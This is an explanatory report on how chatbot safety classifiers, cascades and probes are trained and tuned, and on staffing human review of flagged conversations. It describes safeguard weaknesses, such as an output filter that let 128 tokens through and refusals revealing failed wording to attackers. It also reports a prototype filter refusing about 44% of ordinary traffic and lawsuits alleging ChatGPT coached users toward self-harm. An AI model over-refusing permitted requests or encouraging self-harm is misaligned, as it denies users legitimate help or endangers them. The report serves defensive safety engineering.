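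The software around a filter can fail too. In tests of an early Anthropic system, Sharma and colleagues found that users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, because the program that should have stopped it failed to do so.

### Training a classifier from a constitution

Real examples of the most dangerous conversations are scarce, so Anthropic has language models write them. The process starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not say. In the example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues describe the steps:

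1. Staff write the harmful and harmless lists. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless one includes listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry.
2. A model without the usual safety training writes questions on the listed topics, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known attacks. A further model makes up new attacks.
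4. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions, which Anthropic gets from contractors, and train a language model on the whole collection.
5. They choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false alarms on ordinary conversations below a fixed limit.

Without the harmless list, a classifier can learn to block all discussion of chemistry. Anthropic's prototype, which put security first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. To lower this rate, the researchers expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more widely.

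Adding only harmless examples can make a filter miss more harmful replies. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe and trained their classifier on them. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier now treated whole topics as safe. They then paired each safe reply with an unsafe reply to the same prompt, similar in length and vocabulary, so that the classifier had to learn what made the unsafe one dangerous. This second round of training, on 106,043 replies, cut false positives on the six test sets by 38%.

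The safe and unsafe replies in each pair have to come from the same source. In an early attempt, one model wrote the safe replies and another the unsafe ones. The classifier got 88% of the held-out pairs right but improved by only 0.16 points on the wider tests. The researchers think it had partly learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart.

Classifiers that check text during generation are also hard to train, because each label covers a whole exchange and the harm may start partway through. If training marks every token of a harmful exchange as harmful, the classifier learns to flag harmless openings. Lenin and colleagues mark where the harm begins and label only the text from that point as unsafe. Cunningham and colleagues train a probe without such marks, giving the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange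 as harmless without penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty.

When a new danger appears, staff can add a line to the constitution and generate new examples. The method still depends on someone thinking of the danger, and on the artificial conversations resembling real ones.

### How a cascade works

A cascade runs a cheap filter on all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to a costlier one. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage version in which both filters were language models that judged whole exchanges. The smaller model, which cost about a third as much to run as the larger, checked everything and sent on about 10% of the traffic. Because a flag led to another check rather than a refusal, the researchers could set the smaller model to be overcautious. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this escalation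 to referring a customer to a manager.

If the larger model uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, running it alone on 100 exchanges uses 100 units. In the cascade, the smaller model uses about 33 units to check all 100 exchanges, and the larger one uses 10 units on the ten that reach it, for a total of about 43. The smaller model accounts for more than three quarters of that total. In practice, the cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the first exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software.

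The final system replaces the smaller model with a probe, which removes most of the remaining cost. While Claude writes, the probe scores the exchange after each token. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Out of 100,000 requests, the probe would send about 5,500 to the classifier, and the system would refuse about 50.

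Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a slightly different cascade. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model judges the rest, about 8% of cases. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, this cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. If the probe raises a false alarm with a very high score, the language model never checks it.

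### What the cheaper system changed

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of the chatbot and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of requests and cost about 40 times less than the first exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs they tested, with the cost of the 2025 design set at 100:

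| Design | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is large on any measure, but the fall in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different kinds of test. The first is the increase in refusals over an unguarded chatbot in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The second is the share of requests that the new system flagged during a month of live traffic. In the 2026 study, a version of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.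 Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

An average over all users also doesn't show which users are refused more often. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more for questions about chemistry. The refusal rate also depends on the subjects the constitution covers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved 2025 method to a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, several times the figure for chemical weapons alone.

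### Everyday harms, other languages and long conversations

Weapons chemistry is an unusually clear category because experts can mostly agree on which instructions are dangerous. Judging hate, harassment and encouragement of self-harm depends more on who is speaking, to whom and why. Of 3,107 apparent errors on the test sets that Lenin and colleagues examined, about 19% involved a wrong test label and 18% a disagreement over policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives the example of a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", which is harmful under one label and safe under another because it is a language exercise aimed at nobody.

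Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose one). *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that on user prompts, the largest version of Qwen3Guard scored about three to five points higher in each language with the strict setting than with the loose one. Which setting scores better depends on where a test's makers drew the line between safe and unsafe, and an operator might draw it elsewhere.

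Language makes a much bigger difference. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 moderation systems on 1,341 messages in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The messages covered hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, violence and other misconduct. These are the F1 scores of four open models:

| Model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
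|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82 | 87 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79 | 69 | 39 | 2 |

WildGuard did almost as well as the best models in Singlish but was useless in Tamil, so an operator cannot assume that a good score in one language carries over to another. Most of the systems also treated a Singlish expression about jumping onto the railway track as a sign of self-harm, although Singaporeans use it to show frustration.

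Some of the test's messages came from a search for mistakes made by five systems, including Llama Guard 3, which puts those systems at a disadvantage. About 77% of the messages are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, above the average of every system tested. A high score therefore doesn't show that ordinary users would find a filter bearable.

A reply can also push a lonely user towards despair without any rude words. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) tested classifiers on this kind of implicit harm. Older models trained to detect toxic language did poorly, and Llama Guard 3 did only moderately better.

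Long conversations are hard for both chatbots and filters. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open chatbots gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but this did not reliably predict their later behavior under sustained pressure. *LongGuard* (2026) tested filters on texts from 250 tokens (roughly a page) to 32,000 tokens (a short book). Over that range, the filters' recall fell by about 50 percentage points on average, while their performance on harmless text barely changed.

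Most of the loss came from dilution. The filters missed far more when the extra length was harmless text than when it was the harmful passage repeated. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with their probes, and improved them by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average over the whole text.

A filter that checks each message separately keeps harmless messages from masking a harmful one, but it misses harm that builds up gradually. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), filters that processed the entire transcript separated risky conversations from safe ones almost perfectly. However, the conversations were artificial. The filters also had to reprocess the whole transcript each time, and they did not show at which turn the risk appeared. An operator could run one check on the latest exchange and another on a sliding window of recent messages, though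 neither would detect a pattern spread over several weeks of chats.

### What happens when a filter fires

The operator decides what the chatbot does when a score passes the threshold, and a false alarm costs the user more in some cases than in others:

- The chatbot can refuse, or stop partway through a reply. This prevents the harm at once, but it annoys a harmless user and shows a hostile one which wording failed.
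- It can give a safer reply, for example by explaining the general chemistry without the procedure. A resident who mentions suicide needs helpline details and a sympathetic answer, and a blunt refusal could make matters worse.
- It can show a warning and carry on. This suits insults and borderline requests, where the filter is often wrong.
- The operator can suspend the account. A single flag is weak grounds for this, because even a good filter flags many innocent people. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who set off the classifiers repeatedly.
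- The system can open a case for a reviewer, with or without blocking the reply. Each case takes up staff time.

The same classifier can trigger several of these actions at different scores. The city might send a reviewer any conversation that scores above 0.5 for harassment, but block a reply only if it scores above 0.9.

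## Setting thresholds and calculating the review load

The city in the last example sends a reviewer any conversation that scores above 0.5 for harassment. That threshold determines how many reviewers the city needs and how many abusive conversations go unreviewed. An operator can estimate both before launch if it knows roughly how common harmful conversations are and has measured its filter's recall and false positive rate.

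### Why most flags are false alarms

If a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A filter with 90% recall catches 900 of the harmful ones. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags 49,995 harmless ones, so under 2% of the 50,895 conversations it flags are harmful.

The same steps give a general formula. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the filter correctly flags a share r × b of all conversations and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b), so

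precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

The hypothetical filter in the earlier table had a false positive rate ten times higher but still reached 27% precision, because harm was 200 times more common in its traffic.

Odds make it easier to see which improvements to the filter would help most. Before filtering, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by r ÷ f, here 180, to about 1 to 56. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would improve the odds by only a ninth, while halving the false positive rate would double them. To reach 50% precision by itself, this filter could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

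OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### From flags to reviewers

Reading all 10 million conversations at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours a day. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day gets through 360 conversations, so the operator would need about 27,800 reviewers. With the filter, reviewers read only the flagged cases. Each case takes three minutes, because the reviewer has to understand the context and reach a decision, but 424 reviewers are enough.

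The operator can then add a more expensive model that checks only the conversations the cheap filter flags, as in the cascades described earlier. If this model recognises 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it passes on 855 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Cases to read each day | Share harmful | Harmful conversations missed | Reviewers on duty |
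|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 27,800 |
| Cheap filter, then people | 50,895 | 1.8% | 100 | 424 |
| Cheap filter, costlier model, then people | 1,855 | 46% | 145 | 16 |

The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. It shows how many reviewers must be on duty each day, so an operator whose staff work five days a week has to employ about 40% more.

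The more expensive model reduces the number of reviewers needed by more than 400 but misses 45 harmful conversations a day. To find those 45, people would have to read the 49,040 cases the model discarded, or about 54 hours of reading for each harmful conversation found. An operator might pay for that much reading to catch a death threat but would be unlikely to pay for it to catch an insult.

### When two filters make the same mistakes

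These figures are too optimistic for most real systems. The operator probably measured the second model's 2% false positive rate on ordinary harmless conversations, but the model receives only the harmless conversations that the first filter has already flagged. These include crime novels, nursing students' questions about overdoses and other text that resembles harmful content. If the model wrongly flags 20% of them, it sends reviewers about 10,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Precision drops from 46% to 8%, and the operator needs about 90 reviewers instead of 16. The operator can get a more accurate estimate by testing the second model on the first filter's output.

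In a cascade, the second model never sees the 100 harmful conversations that the first filter misses each day, so it cannot catch them. To catch them, an operator has to run two filters on all traffic and act when either one flags a conversation. If the filters' errors were unrelated, only five of the 100 would escape both. But OpenAI warns that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation, and two filters that read only the latest message would both tend to miss such cases. If the other filter missed 60 of the 100, all 60 would escape each day instead of five.

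Running two filters side by side also combines their false alarms. At the rates used here, the pair would flag about 250,000 conversations a day and require nearly 2,100 reviewers. Using both makes sense only when they work in different ways, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do, and when the operator can combine their scores before sending a conversation to a reviewer.

### How common the dangerous conversations are

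A base rate of one in 10,000 is realistic. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the same rate, although it counts messages rather than conversations. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

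The message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and passing thoughts, while the user figure covers only explicit planning or intent. A person in crisis may also send many such messages in a week and still count as one user. The two figures are therefore not interchangeable, and an operator has to decide whether its filter counts messages, conversations or people before using a published rate to plan staffing.

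If one in 2,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the same lightweight filter would have 8% precision and the cascade 81%. The operator would need 44 reviewers and would miss 725 harmful conversations a day, five times as many as before.

ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) applied OpenAI's 0.15% to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then and arrived at about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. The total had reached 1.2 billion by 2 November, according to an OpenAI product head quoted in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the 0.15% still held, it would now mean 1.8 million people a week, or about 257,000 a day. Even if a filter caught all of them and raised no false alarms, spending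 three minutes on each would take more than 2,100 reviewers. For a danger this common, the chatbot has to handle most cases in its own replies, and people can take only the most urgent ones.

The 0.15% may not have held. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users change, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect when the events are so rare. The worked example shows how large. An operator that knows its filter's error rates can estimate the base rate from the share of traffic the filter flags:

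b = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f).

The cheap filter flags 0.509% of conversations. With the correct false positive rate of 0.50%, the formula gives an estimate of one person in danger per 10,000 conversations. If the operator believes the false positive rate is 0.49%, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point, the estimate roughly doubles to 2.1 per 10,000.

### What a better filter saves

In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that looks for child sexual abuse, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Unlike the hash lists described earlier, it can find images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool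 and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse.

The two results are equivalent. If the number of true finds stays the same while the number of flags falls to 52% of its previous level, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.9. The Indian Express (2026) attributes the figures to early testing with partners, but Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* and Newsroom America attribute them to OpenAI's own evaluation.

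A doubling alone isn't enough to work out how many of the flags are right. Precision might have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%. It cannot have started much above 52%, because the new tool would then have found more abusive images than it flagged.

The number of reviewers saved also depends on how many conversations were flagged to begin with. If the cheap filter in the worked example flagged 48% fewer conversations and still caught 900 harmful ones, precision would rise only to 3.4%, but the operator would need about 200 fewer reviewers. The same cut for the costlier model would raise precision from 46% to 89% but save only about eight reviewers. It would also be much harder, because false alarms would have to fall from 1,000 a day to about 110.

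Three of OpenAI's partners reported results for the classifier, but each measured something different. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That is precision at a high threshold, and it would be lower if fal had counted less certain flags. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which measures how the company acted on the flags. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one kind of image. To forecast its own review load, an operator has to run the classifier on a sample of its own traffic, because these three figures cannot be combined into an estimate.

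### Deciding when to act

The calculations so far use a given threshold. To choose one, an operator has to decide which mistake is worse and by how much. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, C_false the cost of acting on a harmless one and C_miss the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

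p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. The operator should then act on a conversation even when 98 out of 100 similar conversations are harmless.

By this standard, the cheap filter's queue, at 1.8% harmful, is worth reviewing on average. But the rule applies to each conversation, and parts of the queue may fall below the threshold. Suppose the lower-scoring half holds only 50 of the queue's 900 harmful conversations. That half is 0.2% harmful and not worth reading, while the other half is 3.3% harmful. The cases that the costlier model discards are about 0.09% harmful, so people should read them only if a miss is more than about 1,090 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

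The rule also assumes that acting prevents the harm. If reviewers miss harmful cases or act too late, the threshold rises and fewer conversations are worth reviewing. Suppose a harmful conversation costs 100 and a review costs 1 whatever the reviewer finds. A perfect review is then worthwhile when p is above 1%. In the earlier calculation, reviewers recognised 80% of harmful cases and acted in time on half of those, so a review prevented only 40% of the harm. That raises the threshold to 2.5%, and reviewing the cheap filter's whole queue is no longer worthwhile.

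Each possible action needs its own threshold, because false alarms differ so much in cost. These ratios for a conversation that may signal suicide are invented:

| Action | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Add helpline details to the reply | 999 | 0.1% |
| Send the conversation to a duty worker | 99 | 1% |
| Ask the police to visit | 1 | 50% |

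Costs can also differ between users, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that the rule then gives each case its own threshold. An operator could set a lower threshold for children's accounts.

False alarms are sometimes worse than misses. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) describes a filter for malicious edits and assumes that wrongly flagging a good edit does more harm than missing a bad one. If it does nine times as much harm, the filter should flag an edit only when the probability that it is malicious is above 90%. The assumption makes sense for an encyclopedia, because another editor can repair a missed edit, but a volunteer whose honest work disappears may not come back.

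### From scores to probabilities

The rule requires a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one, because developers commonly train on a mixture with far more harmful examples than live traffic contains. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an example from the training mixture is harmful. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 1 to 101, a probability just under 1%. An operator that wants to act at a probability of 1% therefore has to set this classifier's threshold at about 0.99. A threshold of 0.01 would flag a huge number of harmless conversations.

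Operators can also skip the conversion and try many thresholds on a sample of conversations that people have labelled, add up the cost of the mistakes at each, and keep the threshold with the lowest total cost. In the Wikipedia study, a threshold found this way led to a lower cost than the theoretical one. Once a false alarm cost more than 30 times as much as a miss, the lowest-cost threshold was 1, the highest possible score, which made the filter useless.

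This method requires a lot of labelling when harms are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need a million conversations to contain about 100 harmful ones, and labelling the sample at one minute per conversation would take nearly 17,000 hours. Operators therefore have to add harmful examples from elsewhere and correct for the sample containing a higher share of them than real traffic does.

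Neither method accounts for how many reviewers the operator has. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that the theoretical threshold depends only on the costs, and looks for ways to adjust it when resources are limited. In the worked example, 16 reviewers can read 1,920 cases a day and receive 1,855. If traffic grew by half, as ChatGPT's weekly users did in about a year, the reviewers would receive about 2,780 cases a day and leave some 860 unread.

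The simplest remedy is to sort the queue by score, so that reviewers see the cases most likely to be harmful first. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's image classifier produces risk scores for this purpose. Sorting limits the damage, but the real threshold becomes the score at which reviewers run out of time, and it rises with traffic even though nobody has decided to raise it. Under the cost rule, the operator needs more reviewers if the unread cases still have a probability of harm above the agreed threshold.

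### Who sets the costs

Somebody has to decide whether to treat a missed suicide threat as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary review, or 10,000 times, because no measurement shows the right ratio. An operator that chooses alone has a reason to set the ratio low, because it pays the reviewers and loses customers who are tired of refusals, while the harm from a miss falls mostly on the user, a victim or a family.

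Lawsuits move some of that cost back to the operator. OpenAI said in February 2026 that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. The Indian Express reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The courts have not yet decided whether these claims are true, but the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to lower its thresholds.

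Pressure of this kind can also push thresholds too low, because the people hurt by false alarms are less visible. With the cheap filter alone, strangers would read nearly 50,000 harmless conversations a day, some of them very private. False alarms can also harm users in other ways. When OpenAI's new safeguard against child abuse material flags a conversation, ChatGPT deletes it, shows a warning and locks the user out for 24 hours. Someone flagged for writing about their own childhood abuse would feel accused.

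Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of acting on a harmless message and the harm of missing an abusive one, even if the operator has never discussed it. If the city's harassment scores are true probabilities, sending a conversation to a reviewer above 0.5 implies that an unnecessary review is as bad as missed harassment, which few residents would accept. Blocking replies above 0.9 implies that blocking a harmless reply is nine times as bad as letting an abusive one through. A city council can debate that ratio without knowing how a classifier works.

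## Staffing and running human review

The calculations so far mostly assume that a reviewer who opens a harmful conversation will recognise it. Experiments on people who look for rare things suggest that many reviewers will miss it, even when the evidence is clearly visible. An operator that understands these errors can design the work to reduce them and measure how many remain.

### Why people miss rare cases

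Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner wanted to know how well people find knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), they asked people to find a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People did surprisingly badly when the tool rarely appeared. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), miss rates in later experiments rose from about 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

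People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Training doesn't remove prevalence effects. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found them in new screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals across the studies they combined.

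The same effect seems to occur when people read text. In a simulated office job, each person handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each person saw only three of them at that rate. Handling emails is closer to a moderator's work than looking for tools, but a moderator usually has to judge what a message means, which is harder than spotting a suspicious email.

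Attention also falls during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted people after a quarter of their searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. The researchers attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A moderator who has just dismissed 50 harmless chats in a row may well start thinking about something else.

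### Poor judgment or a misplaced criterion

A reviewer can miss a threat because she cannot tell it from a joke, or because she noticed it but wanted more evidence before reporting it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose separating these causes with signal detection theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). The theory assumes that every conversation gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which is stronger on average for harmful conversations but overlaps with the impressions harmless ones give. The reviewer reports a conversation when this impression exceeds her personal cut-off, called the criterion.

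If H is the share of harmful conversations she reports and F the share of harmless ones she reports, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. A high d′ means the reviewer distinguishes the two groups well. A positive c means she leans towards finding nothing wrong, and a negative c means she leans towards reporting.

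*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives results for 141 people that show how this works. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

| How often a target appeared | Targets found | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of searches | 58% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% of searches | 40% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

People could tell targets from other objects about equally well in both conditions. When targets were rare, they demanded more evidence before reporting one.

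Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity moved the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results and the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of searches, which is more often than harm appears in many moderation queues.

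Low sensitivity and a misplaced criterion need different remedies. Better training, clearer rules and more context can improve sensitivity, but they don't correct a misplaced criterion. Langer and colleagues note that judging whether an output is unfair requires a standard of fairness. Similarly, a reviewer who judges harassment needs a written definition of it.

A criterion that rises as harm becomes rarer is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad. Operators usually think a miss is much worse. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the criterion that minimises total cost is

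c = ln[(harmless ÷ harmful) × (C_false ÷ C_miss)] ÷ d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The cheap filter in the last section sent reviewers 49,995 harmless conversations and 900 harmful ones a day. Give the reviewers a d′ of 2.4, as in the table. If they act as though both mistakes cost the same, their best criterion is 1.67, and they report only 32% of the harmful conversations. If they act as though a miss is 99 times as bad, it is −0.24, and they report 93%, along with about 8,400 harmless ones.

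So the city council can agree a ratio of 99 to 1, and the reviewers can undo it without breaking a rule.

The criterion can also move the other way. When people sort examples into categories without learning whether they were right, and one category becomes rare, they tend to widen it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback reversed this effect and made people too reluctant to use the rare category. A moderator who seldom sees a real threat and never learns whether her decisions were right might begin to count sarcasm as a threat. Operators should measure both misses and false alarms, since either could be increasing.

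### When reviewers follow the machine

Most reviewers see a conversation because a filter flagged it, often with a score attached. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, overseers were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one.

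*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on decisions made jointly by people and AI. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23.

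The effect of combining people with an AI system depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments with the same interface and similar participants, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the combination 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the combination 90%.

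Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. They found performance losses in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most moderation requires. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The results varied a great deal between experiments, and the AI systems are now old. Even so, the results suggest it is useful for an operator to find out, before hiring anyone, whether reviewers would be better than the filter at the cases they would be sent. They probably would be when the right decision depends on parts of the conversation that the filter didn't read. If reviewers are no better, giving them the final decision may make outcomes worse.

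Reviewers can also trust a filter too little. When fewer than 2% of its flags are right, they learn that it is nearly always wrong and may dismiss cases by reflex. If a better model makes 46% or more of the flags right, reviewers are tempted to confirm everything. Improving a filter can therefore change which mistakes reviewers make, so the operator has to retest the reviewers after each major update.

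Repetition also biases reviewers. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, professional content moderators judged headlines they had already seen to be more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Moderators are especially exposed to this effect because they see the same falsehoods repeatedly. Prompting them to think about accuracy protected them, and such a prompt would be easy to add to a review screen for misinformation.

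### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers who reach different verdicts on the same conversation cannot both be right, so operators often use agreement as a check on quality. The simple percentage is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose each of two reviewers marks 20 of 1,000 conversations as harmful, but only ten are the same. They agree on 980 cases, or 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

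κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two reviewers who each flag 2% of items can agree on 98% of all items even though each does not flag half of the items the other flags. If they each flagged 2% at random, they would agree 96.08% of the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

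Some disagreement between reviewers comes from the rules rather than careless reading, as with the disputed labels that Lenin and colleagues found in their test sets. If two careful reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of insult, the operator should rewrite the rule. High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are accurate, because they may all miss the same coded threat.

### Time, language and context

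At 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 700 words in the three minutes allowed earlier for each case, but a 6,000-word chat would take 25 minutes. Operators shorten the work by directing reviewers to the relevant passage. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes software that finds the part of a video likely to break the rules. It also describes tools that group near-identical items so that one decision covers them all.

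Highlighting a passage in a chat directs the reviewer's attention to what the filter flagged. If a teenager's chat contains a rude joke in message 12 and a hint of self-harm in message 40, and the filter highlights only the joke, the reviewer may close the case without seeing the hint of self-harm. For the most serious categories, the operator should give the reviewer the whole conversation and enough time to read it.

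Staffing is harder when users speak several languages. Keeping one duty worker available at all hours took more than four full-time employees, so a city that wants the same cover in five languages needs about 21, most of whom would have little to do at night. Machine translation is cheaper, but it can lose the meaning the reviewer needs, as with the Singlish expression about railway tracks that most filters misread. A sensible compromise is to machine-translate urgent messages immediately and have a fluent reviewer check the decisions the next day.

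### What the work does to reviewers

Moderators spend their days reading threats, sexual abuse and accounts of self-harm. Reviewing chatbot conversations adds another strain, because the user may be frightened and confiding something they believe is private, and the reviewer often never learns what happened to them.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* lists the usual support that operators may provide: licensed counsellors, group therapy and screening of applicants for suitability. It gives no evidence of how well these measures work. Screening can become an excuse to hire people who seem tough and then offer them little help.

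Operators can reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material by grouping duplicates, blurring images until a reviewer chooses to look, letting staff leave a queue without giving a reason, and limiting the hours anyone spends on the worst material. These measures cost money because people who spend less time on disturbing cases close fewer of them. Paying reviewers by the number of cases they close works against all of these measures.

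### Reading private conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Each extra message the operator shows a reviewer improves her judgment but reduces the user's privacy. When a city runs the chatbot, a reviewer who lives there may also recognise a neighbour.

The obvious precautions are to remove names and addresses before review, show the full conversation only for serious categories, record every time someone opens a chat, and stop staff from searching for people they know. Removing names gives limited protection, because a resident who describes her job, her street and her son's accident is still easy to identify.

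Privacy-preserving aggregate analysis lets staff see patterns without reading chats. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
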